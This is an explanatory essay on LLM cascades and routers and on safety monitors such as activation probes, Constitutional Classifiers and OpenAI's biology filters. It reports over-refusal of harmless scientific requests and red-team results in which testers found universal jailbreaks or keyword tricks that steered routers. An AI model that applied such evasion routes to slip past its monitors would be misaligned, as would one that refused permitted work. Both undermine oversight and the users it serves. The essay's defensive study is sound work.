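Either a cascade or a router can decide when to call the larger model. In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the system defers to the larger model if its confidence in that answer is below a threshold. A router chooses a model based on the request alone, before any model answers. In both designs, the larger model is off by default. A miss, where the larger model is needed but not called, is usually worse than a false alarm, because it leaves the user with a bad answer, while an unnecessary call wastes only a little money.

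Whenever a cascade defers to the large model, it runs both models and the user has to wait for both. Suppose the large model uses 20 times as much compute as the small one and 30% of requests need it. If the small model uses 1 unit per request, the cascade averages 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the large model would average 6.7 units plus the compute for routing. The cascade therefore wastes little compute when the small model uses so much less than the large one, and the delay probably matters more. But a router has less information because it chooses before the small model answers, and a request that looks easy can still get a wrong answer.

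### Chow's reject rule

Deferral goes back to a rule for machines that are allowed not to answer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how a pattern-recognition system should trade errors against rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule in terms of costs: the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs r, and the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, it should reject when

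1 − p > r

Suppose a machine sorts letters by handwritten postcode, and misdirecting a letter is ten times as bad as having a clerk read the envelope. Then r is 0.1, and the machine should give the clerk any envelope it has less than a 90% chance of reading correctly.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rate at each threshold. If the machine's limit on the chance of error rises from 20% to 21%, and it accepts another 2% of all envelopes as a result, about a fifth of those will be wrong. This raises the error rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without anyone checking where the letters went.

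Chow's rule gives the best tradeoff only if the probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they contain errors, using a different threshold for each class can do better.

### The deferral rule

In a cascade, rejecting an answer means running the larger model, which costs money and can also be wrong. Write P for the large model's chance of being right, c for the cost of running it, and L for the loss from a wrong answer. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and deferring has an expected loss of c + (1 − P) × L. Deferring is better when

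p < P − c / L

If the large model is right 95% of the time and costs 2 cents to run, and a wrong answer does $1 of damage, it is worth calling when the small model's confidence is below 0.93. If a wrong answer does only 10 cents of damage, the threshold falls to 0.75. The large model's accuracy also varies between questions, and the small model's confidence is a poor guide to that variation. If both models have a 50% chance of getting a question right, deferring costs 2 cents and doesn't make a right answer more likely.

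The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run the small model on the request and store its answer.
2. Compute a confidence score for that answer.
3. Convert the score into an estimated probability that the answer is right, using questions with known answers.
4. If the probability is at or above the threshold, return the small model's answer.
5. Otherwise, run the large model and return its answer.

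*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a version that uses only 100 examples for step 3. This version also estimates how uncertain the probability itself is, and returns the small model's answer only if that uncertainty is low enough. The larger model can do step 2, since checking an answer takes much less compute than writing one.

Three early systems differed mainly in how they made the decision. FrugalGPT (2023) called commercial models one after another, stopping when a small trained scorer judged an answer good enough. In AutoMix (2023), the small model checked its own answer, and a separate component decided whether to call a larger model, allowing for mistakes in those checks. Hybrid LLM (2024) used a router to predict from the request whether the small model's answer would be about as good as the large model's.

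### Finding a useful confidence score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so one obvious confidence score is the entropy of those probabilities, which is near zero when the model strongly favors a single token. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that average entropy was near zero for both correct and incorrect answers in the small models it tested, so no threshold on that score could separate the two.

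Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tried this at the education nonprofit Khan Academy, with small models that scored students' work and passed uncertain cases to a larger one. The best small model had an AUROC of 0.857, meaning that a randomly chosen correct score had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 86% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Cascades built on two of the small models showed no statistically detectable loss of accuracy compared with the large model. The third small model gave nearly the same confidence every time, and no threshold could close its accuracy gap with the large model.

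*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves that recalibrating a model's confidence scores without changing their order doesn't improve the tradeoff between answering more questions and making fewer errors. If a model gives a score of 95 to both its right and its wrong answers, changing every 95 to 60 may make the score more accurate, but it will still be the same for right and wrong answers.

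In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025), several small models answer the same question, and the system calls the large one if their answers disagree in meaning. This suits open-ended questions, where two good answers may share few words. The method presumably fails when the small models all give the same wrong answer.

### Savings in theory and in practice

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) calculates that a perfect router could match the quality of the best single model at 85% lower cost on average. If the router always chose the most accurate model, it would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. A perfect judge that saw the answers before choosing could cut errors by 66%, which shows how much a cascade could gain from checking an answer first. These are upper bounds because real routers and judges make mistakes.

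Real routers fall well short of ideal ones. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten representative methods using more than 400,000 test instances from 21 datasets and 33 models. Most performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. The main problem was that routers often failed to pick a model that would have answered correctly.

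Some routers also appear to save money by sorting questions by topic rather than by difficulty. Earlier studies had found that routers could halve the number of calls to GPT-4 on a standard test of conversation. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three open-source routers on questions that a small model could answer as well as GPT-4o. The routers still sent 92% to 100% of the easy coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o. Adding math or coding keywords to other kinds of requests switched 98% of those requests to the stronger model.

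Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Between settings of 0.6 and 0.8, the share of math questions that went to GPT-4o fell from 100% to zero, but requests on other topics moved to the weaker model too. A separate threshold for each topic might help, though the system would first have to identify each request's topic. These tests used models from 2024 and earlier, so newer routers may do better.

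### The GPT-5 router and conversations about distress

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem for longer before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and whether answers are correct, none of which measures harm.

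A month later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router. ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

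This trigger calls a more capable model for safety, whereas Anthropic's fallback sends flagged requests to a less capable one. Both choices make sense because the danger in a malware request comes from what a strong model can do, while the danger when someone is suicidal comes from a careless answer.

Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system decides for each message whether to switch models and that the switch is temporary. Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model.

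OpenAI soon changed the destination. According to the October 3, 2025 entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*, an updated version of the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. ChatGPT would therefore send distressed users of other non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, which replies sooner. These users needed a model with the right training, even if it didn't reason the longest.

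Distress is so rare that most alarms would be false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and also flagged 0.5% of the others, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. This many false alarms may be acceptable here, because each one only changes which model answers one message.

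OpenAI has since scaled back the original router. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of its Free and Go plans to the reasoning model, saying it wanted to maximize choice. In March 2026, automatic switching became a setting for paying users. During the GPT-6 rollout that autumn, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* said that on the Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting no longer switched to a higher thinking level for complex requests, even if the user asked ChatGPT to "think harder". The page also said that "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety." A later version omits that sentence but doesn't say that safety switching has ended.

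### Difficulty is not danger

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right, not what somebody might do with it. In Burleigh's tests, the small models were less confident on items that human scorers disagreed about and took longer to score, so their confidence reflected difficulty, as it should in a cascade built to save money.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, and a few messages later asks how high a nearby bridge is. The height is an easy fact and the small model's confidence is very high, so the cascade returns its answer without calling the large model. Another user wants help with an obscure passage of medieval Latin. The small model's confidence is low, so the cascade calls the large one, although the request is harmless.

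Some requests are both dangerous and difficult, such as one for help making a virus more contagious. The small model is unsure how to answer these, so the cascade passes them to its most capable model, which is the outcome a misuse gate is supposed to prevent.

Kassem and colleagues measured where routers send harmful requests. The table gives the share of each kind of request that went to the stronger of two models. The two commercial routers, both from Amazon Bedrock, used different pairs of models than the open-source routers.

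| Router | Easy coding | Easy arithmetic | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source, matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Open-source, BERT | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Open-source, causal language model | 92% | 100% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 69% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 10% |

The first router sent 48 of the 50 harmful requests to the weaker model, Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request in the test. GPT-4o refused all of them when they came without an attack technique, so using it alone would have produced no harmful answers to these plain requests, compared with about 48 using the router. The sample is small and the models are old, but the wide range, from 4% to 69%, suggests that a router's treatment of harmful requests is largely an unintended result of its training.

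A cost-saving router might catch harmful requests that look strange or complicated, but its threshold would not be set for that purpose. For the first router in the table, a threshold loose enough to send most harmful requests to GPT-4o would probably send almost everything else there too, and the savings would disappear.

A safety gate therefore needs examples that people have labeled for danger. With help from mental health experts, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs of distress and to good and bad responses. The labels are still uncertain, since the clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The labels also have to cover more than one message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something very different after earlier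 signs of distress, as with the question about the bridge. ChatGPT now keeps short safety notes for a limited time, so that a warning sign in one conversation can affect its response in another.

A product can use both kinds of trigger if it runs the safety trigger first. If that trigger detects danger, the system chooses the model that is safest for that kind of request. Only the remaining requests go through the confidence test.

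Even with the right labels, a safety router can do poorly on kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) trained routers on records of which models had given harmful answers to which requests, then tested them on categories of harm left out of the training data. They compared each router with a simple policy of always using the model that had done the least harm in training. With two models to choose from, the router reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 23.0% to 22.3%, and in 91% of these tests it sent every new request to the same model as the simple policy. With 44 models, the rate fell from 11.3% to 8.2%. The router did much better on requests from categories included in its training.

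Always using the least harmful of the 44 models has a drawback, because that model refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

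## Probes and small classifiers that screen for misuse

A trigger can detect misuse without a large model of its own. An activation probe checks for signs of misuse in numbers that the guarded model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. Anthropic and OpenAI both use probes to help decide which conversations a slower, more accurate classifier should examine.

### From activations to a score

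A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations encode information about the token and the text before it. A single activation rarely corresponds to a concept a person could name, but the activations for a request about growing a pathogen tend to differ consistently from those for a request about baking bread.

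The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant b:

z = w1 × a1 + w2 × a2 + … + b

The result z, called a logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a probe reads only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a bias b of −1. The logit z is then 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a probability p of 0.62. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. Real probes use thousands of activations or more. Cunningham and colleagues built a probe for Anthropic that reads every layer of the guarded model at once, and versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

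Training adjusts a probe's weights using exchanges labeled harmful or harmless. The aim is to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the probe is confidently wrong. Anthropic has language models write these examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about what is allowed, which is why it calls its safeguards Constitutional Classifiers. In Anthropic's example, the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. A probe needs little data because it has few weights. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about a quarter of their examples, and adding more didn't help.

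### Finding the harmful part of an answer

The probe scores every token, so it can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of 16 consecutive tokens during training so that one odd token doesn't flag a harmless text. If one token has a logit of 12 and the other 15 have −2, the first token alone would give a probability above 0.9999, but the average logit, about −1.1, gives only 0.25. In a harmful passage, most tokens score high, so the average does too. Windows much shorter or much longer than 16 tokens worked worse.

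In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average:

new average = α × current logit + (1 − α) × previous average

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds to new tokens. This version is easier to run because the system needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Another problem is that each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge the exchange token by token. For example, two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation, but one goes on to discuss beer and the other a biological weapon. Ordinary training would label the paragraph harmless in the first and harmful in the second, so the probe would learn to give it about a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

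Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a softmax-weighted loss, which gives each token a different share of the total. If z_t is the averaged logit at token t, that token's share is

e^(z_t / τ) / (sum of e^(z_s / τ) over all tokens s)

The temperature τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose a harmful exchange has three tokens with logits of −3, −3 and 2. The third token gets 98.7% of the weight, and the first two get about 0.7% each. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless without much penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. With equal weights, the two opening tokens would account for 98% of the loss, and training would push the probe to flag them.

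If the same three logits came from a harmless exchange, the third token would still get nearly all the weight, but its high score would be a mistake, so the loss would be large. A large loss makes sense for a probe that monitors an answer as it appears, because a single wrong flag blocks everything after it. Averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both worked best.

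### Why probes are so cheap

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the computation a probe needs for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, assuming 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

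The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, because the guarded model produces them anyway. Relying on those activations also ties a probe to one model, whereas a classifier that reads only text can guard several. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), activation patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one.

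Some other lightweight methods also reuse the guarded model's computation. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability that a model begins its reply with a refusal with the probability that it begins with an agreement.

### Four versions of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests. They increased computation by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described three successors and compared them with their own version of the original design.

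For each system, outside testers could earn rewards of up to $25,000 to $35,000 by getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. An attack that worked on all eight counted as universal.

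| System | Added compute (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
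| Production version with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In the original design, one classifier reads the request and a smaller one reads the answer without seeing the request. Some answers look harmless unless the reader knows the request, so neither classifier has all the evidence. Testers found four universal attacks on this system, which took them 27 hours on average.

The exchange classifier checks the request, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the request as context. Testers found only one universal attack, and it took 100 hours. But this system runs a larger classifier on every answer, so its safeguards need 50% more compute than the original ones.

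The two-stage cascade reduces the compute needed by screening every exchange with a classifier that uses about a third as much as the main one, then escalating about 10% of exchanges. By the cascade formula, it averages 1.3 units of compute per exchange, compared with 3 for running the main classifier on everything, so it should need about 2.3 times less. Reported total compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a newer, more efficient main classifier accounts for a factor of 3, which is more than the 1.8 left for the cascade. Some of the published figures are rounded, which may explain part of the gap between 1.8 and 2.3.

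### The production version

The production version replaces the screening classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a probability of 0.33. If the classifier's logit is only −1, the final score is 0.65 and the probability is 0.66, so a negative classifier logit outweighs a positive probe logit only when it is large enough.

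Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the classifier cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received.

These figures fit the cascade formula well. If the probe uses no extra compute and the main classifier again uses 3 units, the average is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units per exchange. That is 7.9 times less than the earlier cascade's 1.3 units, and Cunningham and colleagues report a reduction of roughly 8 times. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, an older and larger model.

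Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the production version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal attack.

### How much the red-teaming proves

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems, since one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts and five in 569,000 could easily come from equally robust systems. Even the comparison with the original design is uncertain. If the production version were no more robust than the original, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a split at least as favorable to the production version as 1 to 13 would still occur about 15% of the time.

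The evidence is stronger for reading the request and answer together, which all three newer systems do. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. Under the same assumptions, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent, since testers build on what worked before. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions before testing the two cascades, and the systems guarded different models.

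A bounty program can miss a universal attack. No bounty participant found one for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The production version could also have a universal attack that no one has found.

Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% also depends on the baseline. It compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. In the table, the original design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the decrease is about a third. The production version refused more than the two systems before it. Those differences are small and come from different periods and models, so I wouldn't conclude that the probe made refusals more common overall.

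Screening with a probe may have made mistaken refusals more common for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Biologists and chemists could therefore face a much higher refusal rate than the overall rate of 0.05%.

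During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were. They recommend testing the whole system end to end and repeating human red-teaming, because developers who rely only on automated benchmarks can end up optimizing for a limited set of test cases.

### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

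Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors, alone and in pairs, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by testers whose work they hadn't used in training. The probe alone stopped more attacks than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as many as the larger one. The probe and the larger classifier together worked best, and did better than the two separate classifiers together, which use more compute.

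The reason seems to be that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which shows how similarly two detectors order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The classifiers use the text itself, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal processing of it.

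A simple calculation shows why this matters. If two detectors have random errors of the same size, with a correlation of r between them, the typical error of their average is

√((1 + r) / 2)

times the error of each one. With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the error by less than 3%. With a correlation of 0.3, it reduces the error by about 19%.

The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which usually makes results look a little too good. This probably didn't matter much for the pair made up of the probe and the classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

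On the same data, a cascade of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone, with a hundredth of the compute. Since the classifier uses nearly all of the compute, this implies that the probe escalated only about 1% of exchanges. The production version escalates 5.5%, so it uses about an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. Anthropic evidently accepted smaller savings so that the classifier would check more exchanges.

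Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because attackers have less control over a model's activations than over its output. The red-teaming results are consistent with this claim but don't test it separately. In Google's experiments with probes for Gemini, adaptive attackers still got past the probes, which is a reason for caution.

### The 2025 study of cheap monitors

In June 2025, some of the same researchers had published *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which compared several ways of reusing a model's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The detectors read only the prompt, not the answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained separate classifiers of several sizes, which needed between 0.6% and 25% as much compute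 as the guarded model.

| Detector | Assumed compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Guarded model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About the same as the 25% classifier |

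The two probes that use the least compute are trained the same way and differ only in how they combine information from different tokens. One averages over the whole prompt, which works badly for long prompts because one dangerous sentence among a thousand harmless ones has little effect on the average. The other keeps a moving average of the scores and uses its highest value, so a short dangerous passage can still trigger it.

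The third detector adds a question at the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt contains harmful biological information. It then applies the probe to the last token, where the model's activations should contain the relevant information in one place. This takes more compute because the model has to process the extra text, and it was no more accurate than the moving average.

Retraining a copy of the model's last layer turns the copy into a classifier, while the rest of the model does its normal work. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one. The information needed to recognize a dangerous prompt was apparently already available near the end of the model.

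The researchers then used each detector as the first stage of a cascade, with a retrained copy of the entire guarded model as the second. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer both cut compute by more than a factor of 10 without a significant loss of accuracy. Under the assumed figures, a tenfold saving lets the probe escalate about 10% of harmless prompts but the retrained layer only about 6%, because the layer itself uses more compute. For budgets below 5% of the large classifier's compute, the probe was the best first stage.

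Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, even though a weaker probe screened the prompts first. The researchers attribute this to the probe and the classifier making uncorrelated errors. With a low enough first threshold, the probe removed many harmless prompts that the classifier would have wrongly flagged, but few of the harmful ones.

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. More seriously, nobody had tried to attack these detectors. The harmful test prompts included 2,500 from people who were attacking other Claude models and didn't know about the probes. In the 2025 study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they are part of the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. Red-teaming of the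 production version later tested a similar design against people trying to beat it.

### Probes that do more work when they are unsure

A cascade can also fit inside a single probe. A linear probe weights each activation separately, so it can't capture pairs of activations that are suspicious only in combination. Oldfield and colleagues add terms that multiply activations together, from pairs (second degree) up to groups of five (fifth degree).

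Giving each combination its own weight would be impractical, because 4,096 activations form about 8 million pairs and 11 billion groups of three. Each term instead uses its own 64 weighted sums of the activations, which are squared in the second-degree term, cubed in the third-degree term, and so on. Each term needs only about 260,000 weights for a layer of that size.

They train the terms one at a time and freeze each one before adding the next. This makes the probe usable at every stage, and its first stage is identical to an ordinary linear probe. In use, the probe stops as soon as its estimated probability of harm is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. With τ at 0.1, a prompt with a probability of 0.03 or 0.96 needs no more terms, while one at 0.4 goes on to the second-degree term. (This τ is unrelated to the temperature in Anthropic's loss.)

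Oldfield and colleagues tested the probes on four open models with WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive safeguards. The full probe's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than a linear probe's. On one model, a simpler probe that used only pairs did slightly better. For certain categories of harmful prompts, though, the gain in accuracy over a linear probe reached 10%.

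The scores depended much more on how closely the test prompts resembled the training data than on the probe's complexity. For Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe scored 97.8 on prompts held back from the training data but only 88.0 on the separate test set. The full probe fell from 98.3 to 88.9. A developer would probably gain more from collecting more varied training examples than from designing a more complex probe.

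Another possible advantage is that a developer can calculate how much each pair of activations contributed to a decision, though in practice this isn't very informative. For one clearly harmful prompt, the total logit was about 18, and the strongest pairs the researchers highlight added only 0.005 each. They acknowledge that the pairs have no obvious meaning to a human reader.

The experiments covered only prompts, not answers, and adding more terms didn't always improve accuracy. All the terms use the same activations, so if those contain no sign that a request is dangerous, more terms can't help. A separate classifier that reads the text might still detect the danger.

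### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

In the cascade OpenAI described for GPT-5 in August 2025, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls into one of several categories of biological threat and whether the user may see it. OpenAI ran this check on user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

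A small classifier can recognize biology fairly reliably, because this is much easier than recognizing a biological threat. But it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the expensive monitor. Anthropic's probe screens for harm directly, so it can clear most of that homework without the monitor, but detecting harm is harder. The better choice depends partly on how much of the traffic is about biology.

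| Stage | Share of target cases caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the filter is equally good at spotting harmful and harmless biology, the two stages together catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of harmful cases. The figure for ordinary misuse could be higher, because OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including attacks that had worked before and cases that an earlier version had missed. But the share of flags that are correct would probably be much lower in real traffic, where harmful requests are far rarer than in a test set. OpenAI says it accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous conversations.

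The monitor backs up the model's own refusals. In a test run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful attacks on the model. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, found one attack that evaded every layer. OpenAI was working on a fix, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

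OpenAI added activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models in 2026 and kept them for GPT-6 Astra. In higher-risk uses, the classifiers monitor Astra's activations while it generates text. If one fires, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either continues or ends. A false alarm only makes the user wait briefly, so the threshold can be low.

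OpenAI also uses activation classifiers for topic filtering, which now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. It runs them alongside an updated version of the older text-based filter and escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. Adding the activation classifiers helps only if they catch some conversations that the text-based filter misses.

OpenAI tries to keep errors independent between other layers too. It trained GPT-5.6 to refuse dangerous biology requests and trained its classifiers separately, so that a request that got past one would be less likely to get past the other.

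## Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A system can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it or answering with the stronger model. Fable 5, for example, falls back to an Opus model. A student whose question about enzymes the classifier flags by mistake still gets an explanation, while someone trying to design a pathogen gets help only from a model that isn't good at it. This works only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability.

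### When fallback is better than refusal

The cost rule for thresholds can be extended to three choices. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Write H for the loss if the strong model answers a harmful request and W for the loss if the weak model does. A harmless user loses F by getting the weaker answer and R, a larger amount, by getting a refusal. Fallback is better than a normal answer when

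p > F / (F + H − W)

and refusal is better than fallback when

p > (R − F) / (R − F + W)

Suppose R is 1, F is 0.2, H is 10,000 and W is 100. The strong model should answer requests with p below about 0.00002, the weak model should answer those between 0.00002 and 0.008, and the system should refuse the rest. Without a fallback, it would refuse everything above 0.0001. A fallback therefore lets a company act on weaker suspicion while refusing far fewer people.

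The benefit disappears as W approaches H. In this example, the two thresholds meet when W reaches 8,000, and the fallback is never the best choice at or above that value.

W also varies between requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other models could also identify some software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified despite its safeguards. For such requests, switching models does not stop an attacker, although the attacker also gains little from using Fable.

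### The Fable 5 gate, step by step

A request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers check everything the model will read, including the earlier conversation and stored memories. Anthropic calls them an extension of its earlier classifiers, so this step probably resembles the production version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with a probe followed by a second classifier.
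2. If no classifier fires, Fable answers, though a classifier can still stop the answer partway through.
3. If one fires, the request goes to an Opus model, and the system labels the answer with that model's name.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged request is still in the conversation, so it may set off the classifier again unless the user edits it.
5. Opus has safeguards of its own. If they block the request too, the user has to edit it and try again.

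Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, Anthropic refuses flagged requests and returns only a notice that the model has stopped.

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Fable's output to train a competing model). All flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users. Anthropic had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to fall back, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work, even though a programmer might never see a switch.

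The rate is also higher than in earlier systems. If a session has 20 exchanges and flags are independent, flagging 5% of sessions corresponds to flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. That is about five times the 0.05% that the production version flagged in December 2025, when it screened for a much narrower range of content.

Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to vetted users with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The first users were cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic runs with the US government. Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards. Anyone who gets past all of Fable's classifiers therefore has roughly the same access as the vetted users.

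In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers, and the system blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. The result shows that the classifiers recognize openly offensive work, but not how much an attacker could achieve with the actual product, where they could also use Opus 4.8.

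### Four kinds of cyber use

A cybersecurity classifier needs a definition of what to flag, but attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
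| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

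The line between the second and third categories depends on what other companies' models can do. If those models improve, finding a given vulnerability can move from high risk to low risk without any change in Fable. The line is also hard for a classifier to apply, because a request to look for bugs in a program reads the same whether the bugs are obvious or would take a top expert to find. The classifier may not be able to tell which kind they are until Fable starts describing them.

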